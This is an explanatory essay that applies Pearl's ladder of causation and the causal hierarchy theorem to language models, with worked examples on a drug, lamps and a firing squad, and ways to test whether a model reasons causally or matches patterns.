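# Do language models understand cause and effect? Pearl's ladder and what would count as evidence

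## What are the three rungs of Pearl's ladder?

The ladder of causation, devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts questions into three rungs by the kind of knowledge needed to answer them. The first rung, association, covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as whether a patient with a certain symptom is likely to have a disease. The second, intervention, covers the results of actions, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a case that has already turned out one way would have turned out had something been different, such as whether my headache would have gone without the aspirin. Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. For example,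 a shop's sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but they can't show what will happen if the shop doubles a price, because customers may react differently from how they did when the price was high before.

Pearl concluded in the same paper that the learning machines of the time were limited to the first rung, and that none of them could answer a question about an untried intervention, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Large language models now answer questions on all three rungs fluently, and often correctly. But because their training is mostly prediction, it is hard to tell whether those answers come from a causal world model (an internal representation of how things work that the system can reuse for new questions) or from patterns in what people have written about causes and effects.

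Good prediction alone does not show what would happen if someone intervened, as a well-known case from medicine illustrates. In the mid-1990s a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for a standard statistical method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A simpler system, whose rules the researchers could read, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than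 other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to treat asthmatic patients at home would have removed the care that lowered their risk. The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues describe the models as having learned something incorrect. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* more precisely attributes the fault to a mismatch between two questions. The models soundly estimated how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, which is a rung-1 question in Pearl's terms. The hospitals needed to know how likely the patient is to survive at home, which is a rung-2 question. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but it failed for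 asthmatics.

### How a language model learns to predict

A language model is also a predictor, with text in place of patient records. It belongs to the wider class of foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the text "So long and thanks for" yields 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". During training the computer compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the next word was "all", the penalty is 0.82; had it been "that", the penalty would be 2.53. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*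 (2025) writes the total for a text of T tokens as

Loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and training consists of adjusting the network's parameters, over and over, so that this sum shrinks. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models with fully public training records, went through 15.1 trillion tokens in this way. To produce text, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the procedure.

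A network can learn a good deal from predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" calls for some arithmetic, and that other sentences call for facts about authors or flowers. Training also now involves more than prediction. The K2-Horizon developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful actions more likely.

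### Causal graphs, structural causal models and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Missing arrows are as informative as drawn ones, since leaving out an arrow from mud to rain means claiming that mud does not cause rain. Graphs make it easy to spot confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. For instance, severe illness can lead to both aggressive treatment and death, so the treatment looks deadly in the records regardless of its actual effect.

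A structural causal model (SCM) adds the detail that a graph leaves out. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

- a set of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model and which nobody observes;
- a set of variables V whose values the model itself determines;
- one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables;
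- a probability distribution over the background variables.

All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables. Once these have values, the functions determine everything else. Unlike ordinary equations, the functions work in only one direction. The line "mud ← rain" means that rain produces mud, and it can't be rearranged to compute rain from mud.

An intervention in such a model sets X to the value x from outside. It replaces the function that normally produces X with X ← x and leaves every other function and all the background probabilities unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y in the altered model. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is instead the probability of Y among cases in which X happened to take the value x under the original function.

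Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference between seeing and doing with two dice. Let X be the sum of the two numbers and Y the first number minus the second. The chance that Y is zero is 1/6. Anyone who sees that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Now suppose that the person recording the game writes down 2 as the sum, whatever the dice show. This doesn't change the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6.

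### The drug example

The same chapter contains a medical example in which all three rungs give different answers. The model has three observed variables, each either 1 or 0: a symptom Z (high blood pressure), a drug X, and survival Y. There are four background variables. The important one is Ur, a natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of the population has and which the doctors cannot see. The others, Uz, Ux and Uy, stand for chance influences on the symptom, the prescription and survival, and they equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The functions are:

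- Z = 1 if Ur = 1 and Uz = 1. Only resistant patients get the symptom, and 95% of them do.
- X = 1 if Z = 1 and Ux = 1, or if Z = 0 and Ux = 0. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and to 10% of those without it.
- Y = 1 if X = 1 and Ur = 1; or if X = 0, Ur = 1 and Uy = 1; or if X = 0, Ur = 0 and Uy = 0. With the drug, every resistant patient lives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients live and 30% of the others.

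Resistance is therefore a confounder. It raises the chance of getting the drug, by way of the symptom, and it affects survival directly. Multiplying out the probabilities for 10,000 patients gives whole numbers:

| | Resistant | Not resistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and lived | 2,150 | 0 | 2,150 |
| Took the drug and died | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| No drug, lived | 245 | 2,025 | 2,270 |
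| No drug, died | 105 | 4,725 | 4,830 |
| All patients | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

**Rung 1.** An analyst with the hospital's records sees only the right-hand column. Among the 2,900 patients who took the drug, 2,150 lived, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.74. Among the 7,100 who did not take it, 2,270 lived, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.32. The drug appears to raise survival by 42 percentage points.

**Rung 2.** If a public health official gives the drug to everyone, the function for X becomes X ← 1, and the symptom no longer affects who gets treatment. All 2,500 resistant patients live and all 7,500 others die, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official withdraws the drug instead, 70% of the resistant patients live (1,750) along with 30% of the others (2,250), so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.40. On average, the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. It appeared to improve survival in the records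 because 74% of the patients who took it were resistant, compared with 5% of those who did not.

A randomised trial would reveal this, because using a coin toss to decide who gets the drug physically replaces the function for X, much as the do-operator replaces it on paper. Records can sometimes reveal it too, if combined with a causal graph. In this model resistance influences the prescription only through the symptom, so comparing patients who are alike in the symptom removes the confounding. Pearl's formula for such cases is P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z). With the drug, survival is 100% among patients who have the symptom and 1.6% among those who lack it. The symptom occurs in 23.75% of the population, and weighting the two rates by the share of patients in each group gives 0.25 again. The same sum for untreated patients, with rates of 70% and 30.7%, gives 0.40. All these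 inputs are rung-1 quantities, but the graph justifies combining them in this way. Pearl notes that for a graph in which a single observed variable affects both X and Y, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions, and the estimate depends on them entirely.

**Rung 3.** Now take the 4,830 patients who went without the drug and died. Would they have lived had they taken it? The rung-2 answer for the whole population, 25%, is wrong for them, because the way they died is itself evidence about what sort of patients they were. No experiment can settle the question either, since nobody can revive these patients and treat them differently. With the full structural causal model, the calculation takes three steps, for which Pearl's names are abduction, action and prediction:

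1. *Abduction: update on the facts.* Use what happened to revise the probabilities of the background variables. Before we know anything about a patient, the chance of resistance is 25%. Among those who died untreated it is 105 out of 4,830, or 2.2%.
2. *Action: change the equation.* Replace the function for X with X ← 1 and leave the others alone.
3. *Prediction: run the altered model.* With the drug, a patient lives only if resistant, so the answer is 2.2%.

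In symbols, P(Yₓ₌₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) = 0.022, where Yₓ₌₁ is whether the patient would have survived with the drug. Almost all of the patients who died without the drug would therefore have died with it too. The same steps show that 245 of the 2,270 patients who survived without the drug, or 10.8%, would also have survived with it, so about nine in ten would have died had they taken it.

Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors in the example knew what they were doing, which can be checked against the model. Under the doctors' own practice, 4,420 of the 10,000 patients live, compared with 2,500 if everyone takes the drug and 4,000 if no one does. Of the 2,150 patients who took the drug and lived, 645 would have died without it, and of the 750 who took it and died, 225 would have lived without it. The difference of 420 is the number of lives the doctors save compared with giving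 no one the drug. Slightly more patients, about 4,710, would have lived if the doctors had followed the symptom every time.

The three steps also show how the rungs are related. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), leaving the action step empty gives an ordinary rung-1 calculation, leaving out abduction gives a rung-2 one, and a counterfactual generally needs both. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies the same distinction to systems that generate video of traffic, comparing two ways to ask what would have happened had a car braked. The first is to give the system the footage up to that moment and the new action, which produces a plausible future. Only the second answers the counterfactual question, because it first uses the footage of what really followed to infer the state of the road, so that the other drivers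 in the answer move as they actually did.

On rung 3, the three-step procedure defines what a counterfactual means inside a structural causal model, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the answers depend heavily on the model's details, including how the unobserved factors enter. Everyday language also allows another reading. The three steps hold the background conditions fixed and alter a mechanism, while the reading developed in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) keeps the mechanisms and traces the difference back to altered background conditions. On that reading, "had this patient taken the drug" may suggest that the patient would have had the symptom, and so would have been resistant and lived. A test question has to make clear which reading is meant before anyone can mark an answer wrong. Some critics doubt that the higher rungs are meaningful at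 all. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Maudlin on the second rung and Dawid on the third, and reply that anyone who accepts a structural causal model of some domain has already accepted all three rungs, because the model assigns a value to every question on them.

### Why a good predictor can recommend the wrong policy

Suppose a model has learned the first pair of numbers perfectly. It gives treated patients a 74% chance of survival and untreated patients 32%, and its forecasts are accurate for new patients from the same hospital. An official who takes these figures as the survival rates from treating everyone and treating no one will give everyone the drug, and overall survival will fall from 44% to 25%. The 74% forecast held for the patients doctors chose to treat, but the new policy treats everyone, including the three quarters of the population who have no resistance. The drug cuts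 their chance of survival from 30% to zero. *From algorithms to action* makes the general point that such a model predicts outcomes on the assumption that treatment decisions continue as before. That assumption fails if the model is used to change those decisions.

Greater accuracy would not help, as *2-Step Agent* (2026) proves for a predictor that sees a patient's condition X but not the treatment. Let the outcome be Y = X + N·A + noise, where A is the amount of treatment relative to some reference level and N is its effect. If past treatment averaged μ, patients with condition x have an average outcome of x + N·μ. This average is x + 1 both when N = 1 and μ = 1 and when N = −1 and μ = −1, and the spread of outcomes is also the same. The same predictor is therefore perfectly calibrated whether treatment helps or harms, and no amount of data on X and Y can show which is the case.

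The error may also stay hidden after the policy takes effect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that restricts radiotherapy to the patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The policy therefore denies treatment to the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. The survival gap between the two groups widens, so the model's measured ability to tell them apart improves. The formal result covers a simplified setting, with a single yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, but it shows that a harmful policy can pass a check on predictive accuracy.

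The same arithmetic applies to next-token training. Suppose developers trained a language model on case notes from the drug example, and each note recorded only whether the patient took the drug and whether the patient lived. The model would reach its lowest loss by giving "lived" a probability of 0.74 for patients who took the drug and 0.32 for those who didn't. Learning the figure 0.25 would reduce the loss only if the text also contained that figure or something that implied it, such as a report of a trial's result.

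## Does the causal hierarchy theorem rule out causal knowledge in models trained on text?

The causal hierarchy theorem does not by itself rule out causal knowledge in models trained on text. It establishes that, for nearly every system of causes and effects, complete knowledge of one rung is not enough to answer every question on the rung above. In the drug example, the hospital records alone were not enough to determine that the drug lowers average survival. Some researchers conclude that a language model can't get beyond association because it learns by predicting existing text. That conclusion assumes that text is purely observational data, which is false because people write about experiments and mechanisms as well as what they have merely seen.

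### Two models with the same data

In a simple example, two lamps, X and Y, are each on (1) or off (0), and a fair coin U is tossed every round. In the copying model, the coin sets lamp X and a sensor makes lamp Y match it (X ← U, Y ← X). In the common-cause model, the coin sets both lamps and neither affects the other (X ← U, Y ← U). The two models produce identical records, with both lamps on in half the rounds and off in the other half, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1 in each.

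Now suppose someone switches lamp X on by hand, which replaces the line for X with X ← 1. In the copying model, lamp Y comes on too, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1. In the common-cause model, lamp Y still depends on the coin, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2. A longer record would not distinguish the models, since every probability in it is the same under both. Ten rounds with X forced on would almost certainly distinguish them, because in the common-cause model the probability that lamp Y comes on in all ten is only 1 in 1,024. A sentence from the electrician who wired the lamps, saying how they are connected, would also be enough.

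The record still narrows the answer. In half the rounds, the coin turned X on, and Y was on in all of them. Forcing X on would have changed nothing in those rounds. The record doesn't show whether Y would have been on in the other rounds if X had been forced on, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must lie between 1/2 and 1. The two models give the two ends of that range. The same reasoning applied to the hospital records puts survival with universal treatment between 21.5% and 92.5%, and the true figure was 25%.

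### The exact statement

Bareinboim and colleagues consider every structural causal model without causal loops over a fixed, finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. The functions can take any form, and background factors may affect several variables at once. For a given model, a higher rung *collapses* to a lower one if every other model with the same lower-rung facts also has the same higher-rung facts. Perfect knowledge of the lower rung would then be enough to answer any question on the higher one.

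According to the theorem, the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that it had a collapse would be zero. (Formally, the measure is ordinary volume in a space where each point represents all the models that agree on every rung-3 fact.) The lower-rung facts are exact probabilities, as if from unlimited data, so a larger sample would not remove the obstacle.

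Rung 2 never collapses to rung 1, so the "almost" in the theorem matters only for the step from rung 2 to rung 3. If the variables in a model depend on each other, a rival model can reproduce every rung-1 fact with a single hidden factor that sets all of them, as the coin does in the common-cause model. In the rival model, none of the variables affects any other. If the variables are independent, a rival model can include an effect that does not show up in the observed data.

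Rung 3 can collapse to rung 2, as it does in the copying model. Experiments on that model show that lamp Y always matches lamp X, which leaves only one possible answer to what Y would have done in any particular round. Models that collapse this way have measure zero, but they aren't rare in practice, since people build many devices to behave in exactly this way. When chance is involved, though, experiments usually leave counterfactuals open. Suppose a trial finds that half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or half the population may survive only with it and the other half only without it. A patient who had the treatment and died would certainly have died without it under the first hypothesis, but would certainly have lived without it under the second.

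The theorem thus gives a formal basis to Pearl's rule that answering a question requires information from the same rung or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues caution against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Observations combined with assumptions can be enough to answer a higher-rung question, as in the drug example, where the causal graph justified adjusting for the symptom. Under some fairly mild general assumptions, observations can even reveal parts of the graph.

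### The argument about language models

The case for confining language models to rung 1 runs as follows:

1. Rung-1 data about some domain do not settle rung-2 or rung-3 questions about it, unless causal assumptions are added.
2. A language model learns only from rung-1 data. It receives text passively and fits the probability of each token given the ones before.
3. Nothing else in the model or its training supplies the missing assumptions.
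4. Therefore the model can't have rung-2 or rung-3 knowledge, and when it answers such questions correctly, something other than causal understanding explains it.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, defends this argument in its plainest form. Fokoué argues that any system that learns only from observational data, which includes virtually all current language models, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and that neither more data nor a larger network can lift the restriction. In one of the paper's simulations, a predictor learns to rely on a feature whose correlation with the outcome reverses in a second environment. Its error there is about 18 times its error in training, and the ratio does not shrink as the training sample grows. When the predictor also receives the confounder behind the correlation, the ratio falls to 1.06.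 This is good support for the first premise. But the simulated learner sees only columns of measurements, which do not describe how the variables work in the way a sentence in a textbook might.

In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) likens next-token prediction to Granger causality, a statistical notion on which one series of events "causes" another if the past of the first improves forecasts of the second. Pearl regards Granger causality as correlation with a time order. Bai accepts that training text is full of human causal narratives, and that a model can write convincing counterfactuals because it has absorbed their patterns, but still calls the result "predictive mimicry". Bai takes the same view of systems that add reinforcement learning and search, arguing that they can at most imitate patterns already latent in the text and that people have to supply the causal assumptions.

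### Is text observational data?

The second premise confuses how a learner gets its data with what the data are about. Someone who reads the report of a randomised trial doesn't intervene in anything, but the report still gives the result of an intervention. In the lamp example, a record of coin tosses is rung-1 data, while a record of rounds in which someone forced lamp X on is rung-2 data, even for a learner that only reads it.

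The theorem always concerns a particular set of variables. The variables a language model observes directly are tokens, and the theorem implies that a corpus alone can't settle how a page would have continued if someone had overwritten a word against the author's wishes. The theorem doesn't limit what the tokens convey about drugs or lamps. To derive such a limit, one would have to show that the text is a rung-1 record of drugs and lamps, like the hospital's list of who took the drug and who survived.

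Some text fits that description, but trial reports contain rung-2 results, and textbooks and repair manuals describe mechanisms, which are the assumptions that the first premise calls for. Accident investigations contain conclusions about what would have prevented the accident, which belong on rung 3. Accounts of everyday actions are weaker evidence than they seem. People who write that they took a tablet and felt better chose to take it for some reason, just as the doctors in the drug example chose whom to treat, so a large collection of such accounts is also confounded.

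Reinforcement learning can also provide rung-2 information. When a model edits a program, runs it, and is rewarded based on the outcome, that outcome shows the effect of the model's own action in that environment. Bai's claim that such training can only replay patterns from text therefore does not follow from the theorem. The claim might be true, but it would need separate evidence.

### "Correlations of causal facts"

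Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) made this reply early, in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* They suggested a possible "loop hole" in the theorem, which is that the causal assumptions it demands may themselves appear in the observed data. The same researchers formalized the idea a year later in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the fact that air gets colder with altitude. A learner could discover this from thermometer readings taken at many heights, or could read it in an encyclopedia article. Both the readings and the article exist because altitude affects temperature, but the article states the conclusion outright.

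They call a structural causal model M₂ *meta* with respect to another model M₁ if rung-2 questions about M₁ can be answered from the rung-1 distribution of M₂. Their example uses the well-known correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. In M₁, three fair coins determine everything, and the first stands for national wealth. Chocolate consumption X is high if the wealth coin and the second coin both land heads, and the number of laureates Y is high if the wealth coin and the third coin both do. A quarter of countries therefore have many laureates, compared with half of those with high chocolate consumption. Raising a country's chocolate consumption has no effect on its number of laureates, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4.

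The model M₂ has a single variable W, whose value is a causal graph with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, but none between chocolate and prizes. Observing W is a rung-1 act, but anyone who observes it and knows that a quarter of countries have many laureates can work out that the answer to the rung-2 question is 1/4. Any sentence in a training corpus explaining that rich countries both eat more chocolate and fund more research plays the same role as W.

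This example refutes the claim that a learner restricted to passive observation can never acquire rung-2 knowledge, but it shows only that such learning is possible. In the example, W is always the true graph, whereas real text contains both true and false causal claims. A model that learns from such text will pick up both, as Zečević and colleagues point out.

They then propose a much stronger conjecture, which they call correlation of causal facts. It holds that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. They write that proving this would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the text, showing that those facts are the answers with the lowest training loss, and showing that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps nearly infeasible and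 test only the last.

The results are old and mixed. On 20 questions about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, three early models scored between 20% and 50%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but a version of the questions had been online before its training. GPT-4 also answered all six questions correctly in a smaller experiment about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. The model could not have recalled these links from its training text, so it must have taken them from the question and combined them. Even if it recited the general rule for chaining causes, it had to apply that rule to new links, so its answers were not themselves recited. Six easy questions are weak evidence, but researchers have also trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that answered counterfactual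 questions about causal models held out of its training.

Zečević and colleagues nonetheless insist that language models "cannot be causal". They argue that the networks contain no explicit structural equations, and that they answer only some causal questions correctly and would need an infinite amount of suitable text to answer them all. They also argue that understanding arguably means learning from measurements, which reading an article does not involve. None of these reasons follows from the theorem. A network might represent a mechanism without having an equation for it in its design, and no person can answer every causal question either. The point about reading would also disqualify most of what people know about medicine or history. It is also hard to reconcile with a definition in the same paper, which counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right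 rung-2 fact, wherever that fact came from. The 2022 paper was more cautious and left open how far understanding causality differs from knowing it.

### Pearl's changing position

Pearl argued in 2018 that learning machines were stuck on the first rung. Willig and colleagues quote his verdict on large models from social media: "These models are castles in the air." He changed part of his view after trying ChatGPT. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Mackenzie (2023) for *Amstat News*, he said he had had to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal queries, because he had overlooked the possibility that training text would itself contain causal information. With enough prompting, ChatGPT had even given an "A+ answer" to a counterfactual question from the popular book on the ladder that he and Mackenzie wrote. Asked whether AI programs still operated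 only at the level of association, Pearl said that this had changed, and that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore" when the data are text.

Pearl did not concede that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it had no structure into which it could fit new knowledge, and that it would need prompting again from scratch if asked about a different problem with the same causal structure, such as one about inoculation. Experiments can check this claim about ChatGPT's behavior, but the interview describes none. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A program can learn from many games of chess that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can't infer what a move it never tried would do, or what combining two actions would do. That is right for a program that only stores success rates, but one that also has the rules of chess can work out where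 an untried move leads by playing it forward.

Pearl was more exact in an interview for The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, where he said that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because their input already comes from a higher level. For example, doctors have looked at patients and written down their interpretations, and the model summarises what they wrote, along with their biases. This is more accurate than saying that the restrictions no longer hold, because the theorem stands and the input was never confined to rung 1. Pearl added that a language model with only raw data would be in the same difficulty as a person.

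In the January 2026 podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026), Harris asked Pearl why more data and computing power would not be enough for artificial general intelligence. Pearl replied that there are mathematical limitations "not crossable by scaling up", and that today's models summarise world models written by people instead of discovering them from data. When Harris suggested adding the hospital data itself, Pearl answered that, according to the ladder, causation can't be inferred from correlation, nor counterfactuals from interventions, without additional information.

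For hospital data alone, this is correct, and the drug example shows why. But scaling may still help a model that has both the records and the literature. A human analyst also brings outside knowledge to the records, for instance that doctors prescribe according to the symptom, and a language model may have read the same thing. The theorem does not determine whether the model can use that knowledge. In the Peterman Pod interview, Pearl proposes giving a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run some experiments, and seeing whether it can do science without access to articles on the internet. He expects today's language models to fail. But a system that can run experiments has rung-2 data, so the theorem would not explain a failure. The test is also hard to run on an existing model, because disconnecting it from the internet does not remove what it learned from articles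 about smoking during training.

### What the theorem settles about a trained model

If a model reliably gives correct rung-2 answers about some domain, it must have received information beyond the rung-1 data, whether from the training text, its own actions, the user's question, or assumptions built into its design. The theorem therefore constrains where the knowledge came from, but not how the model represents it.

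Suppose two systems have learned about the drug. One has memorised two sentences from a trial report, which state that 25% of patients survive if everyone takes the drug and 40% if no one does. The other has something equivalent to the full structural causal model. Both give the same answers about treating everyone and treating no one, and the theorem is compatible with both. But only the second can work out that about 47% would survive if doctors gave the drug to exactly those patients who have the symptom.

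The theorem also affects how to mark a test. Suppose a language model receives only the record of the two lamps and has to predict what lamp Y will do when someone switches lamp X on. A confident "it will come on" goes beyond the evidence, even if the lamps follow the copying model. The best answer is that the probability of Y coming on lies between 1/2 and 1, and that switching X on a few times would narrow that range.

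## What would distinguish a causal world model from pattern matching?

A test can distinguish a causal world model from pattern matching only if the two would give different answers. The two systems that learned about the drug give the same answers about treating everyone and treating no one, so those questions can't separate them, but a question about a new prescribing rule can. Pearl has long proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which someone tells a machine a simple story and checks whether it can answer the causal questions a person could. Pearl and Mackenzie explain in *The Book of Why* that the test is "mini" because it covers only causal reasoning, and because the builders may encode the story in any form they like, so the machine doesn't have to learn it from experience.

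Their main example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain passes on the order, and two soldiers, A and B, shoot. Both soldiers fire only on the captain's signal and never miss, and one bullet is enough to kill the prisoner. The story allows questions on all three rungs:

- *Association.* We learn that A fired. Did B fire? Yes, because A fires only if the captain signals, and B obeys the same signal.
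- *Intervention.* A decides to fire without an order. What happens? The prisoner dies, but B presumably doesn't fire, because A's decision has no effect on B.
- *Counterfactual.* The prisoner is dead. Would he be alive if A had held his fire? No, because B's bullet would have killed him.

Records of past executions would not be enough to answer the second and third questions, because in every record either all five events (order, signal, two shots and death) happened or none did.

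### Four explanations of a correct answer

When a language model answers the third question correctly, there are at least four possible explanations.

- *Recall.* The training text contained the answer, and the model reproduces it. This is a serious possibility here, since the story comes from a popular book and Mackenzie's interview with Pearl prints ChatGPT's correct answer in full.
- *A shortcut.* Some feature of the test item gives the answer away. If every story in a test happens to include a backup cause, "the outcome would have been the same" is always right.
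- *Local rules.* The model has learned many small regularities, for instance that soldiers obey orders, that people who are shot die, and that removing one of two sufficient causes changes nothing. Each works for its own kind of situation, but nothing makes them fit together.
- *A reusable causal model.* The model represents what depends on what in the story. It works out each answer by changing one part of that representation and leaving the others alone.

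Only the last is a causal world model. It is hardest to distinguish from local rules, because a causal model also consists of small pieces, one for each mechanism. But in a causal model the same pieces produce the answers on every rung, so changing one piece changes every answer that depends on it.

The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when a tester alters the question:

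| | Names change | A mechanism changes | Two interventions combine | Needed information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Fails, unless the model recognises the original | Gives the old answer | Fails, unless the text covered the combination | Gives the old answer |
| Shortcut | Succeeds if the cue doesn't depend on names | Fails if the cue stays and the answer changes | Succeeds only if the cue still fits | Score hardly drops while the cue remains |
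| Local rules | Succeeds with familiar kinds of things | Succeeds if some rule fits the new mechanism | Often fails if the effects interact | Fills the gap with a typical case |
| Causal model | Succeeds | Gives the new answer | Succeeds | Reports that the answer is open, or gives a range |

A tester can change the names in a problem but keep its causal structure, for example by turning the soldiers into two valves, either of which floods a tank when a controller sends a signal. This tests whether the reasoning stays the same regardless of which particular things fill the roles, a property that *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) calls role-filler independence. Pearl in effect predicted that ChatGPT lacks this property when he remarked that it would need fresh prompting for an inoculation problem with the same structure. Renaming is a fair test only if the question itself describes the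 mechanism. Even an expert on drugs can't answer a question about headaches if "aspirin" becomes "blick" and the question doesn't say what blick does.

Suppose the captain now signals only to A, and B fires whenever A does. The records would look the same as before, but two answers change. If A fires without an order, B now fires too, and if A had held his fire, the prisoner would have lived. A causal model needs to change only one mechanism to get both answers right, whereas a collection of local rules may get only one right.

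**Combinations.** In the original story, suppose the court has given the order. The prisoner still dies if only A or only B is disarmed, but he survives if both are. A system that had learned the two separate results and added them together would predict that he dies even when both are disarmed.

Another test is to delete information that the answer depends on. If the story leaves out how B decides whether to fire, the counterfactual question has no definite answer. A confident "he would still be dead" is then only weak evidence of pattern matching, because most people would also assume that B obeys the captain. The test is more informative when nobody could guess the missing part, such as an arbitrary probability. If a model scores just as well without the numbers, it was probably not calculating its answers from them.

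### How much is a passed test worth?

Passing a test supports one explanation over another to the extent that the first made a pass more likely. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | causal model) / P(pass | rival explanation).

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds we gave the causal model beforehand by this ratio gives the odds we should assign it afterwards.

Suppose a causal model would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a shortcut would pass it 87% of the time. A pass is then 1.09 times as likely with a causal model, so someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of a causal model from 50% to only 52%. The pass rates in this paragraph are invented, although Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, did reach 87% on a well-known set of causal puzzles with a simple classifier that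 used only surface features. If a causal model would pass a harder test 90% of the time and a shortcut 20%, the ratio is 4.5, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to 82%. The harder test is also more informative if the language model fails. A failure is eight times as likely with a shortcut (80% against 10%), so it lowers the probability of a causal model from 50% to 11%.

Testers gain more from questions on which shortcuts should fail than from more questions of the first kind. If the causal model had exactly a 95% chance of answering each question correctly and the shortcut had 87%, and the questions were independent, a score of 95 out of 100 would favour the causal model by about 36 to 1. But nobody knows the success rate of the best available shortcut. If it is also 95%, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many questions are added.

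The likelihood ratio also depends on which rival explanation the causal model is compared with. On the firing-squad question with new names, a causal model might succeed 90% of the time, recall 20% and local rules 85%. Success would then favour the causal model over recall by a factor of 4.5, but over local rules by only 1.06. If contamination has put the new version in the training text, recall might succeed 80% of the time, and the ratio against recall would fall to about 1.1. Ratios from separate tests can be multiplied, so two ratios of 4.5 give about 20, but only if the tests are independent under each explanation. If the same trick works on both tests, passing the second adds little evidence.

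### Mixtures and single domains

The four explanations can also be true of the same model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues from studies of networks' inner workings that this is normal. By its account, a language model runs many mechanisms of uneven quality in parallel, and these may support, duplicate or outweigh one another before the model produces a single answer.

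If a language model used a causal model on 70% of questions and a shortcut on the rest, it would score 92.6% on the easier test and 69% on the harder one, assuming the earlier pass rates are success rates on single questions. Scores on the easier test can only vary between 87% (all shortcut) and 95% (all causal model), so it is hard to tell from them how often the model uses each method. Scores on the harder test can vary between 20% and 90%, so they give a reasonable estimate of the share of questions on which the model reasons causally.

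A score of 69% could have two explanations. The model may switch unpredictably between methods in every domain, or it may have good causal models of seven domains out of ten and none of the other three. Testers can tell which by reporting the score for each domain separately. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) hypothesises that deep learning systems often reach real understanding, but that it is highly fragmented and rarely completely general. The second explanation would fit this hypothesis. The paper does not claim that its criteria are enough for causal understanding, or that language models meet them. Still, the hypothesis is a reason not to assume that a model that succeeds with lamps and switches will also succeed with medicine.

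### Does the number of possible questions force a compact model?

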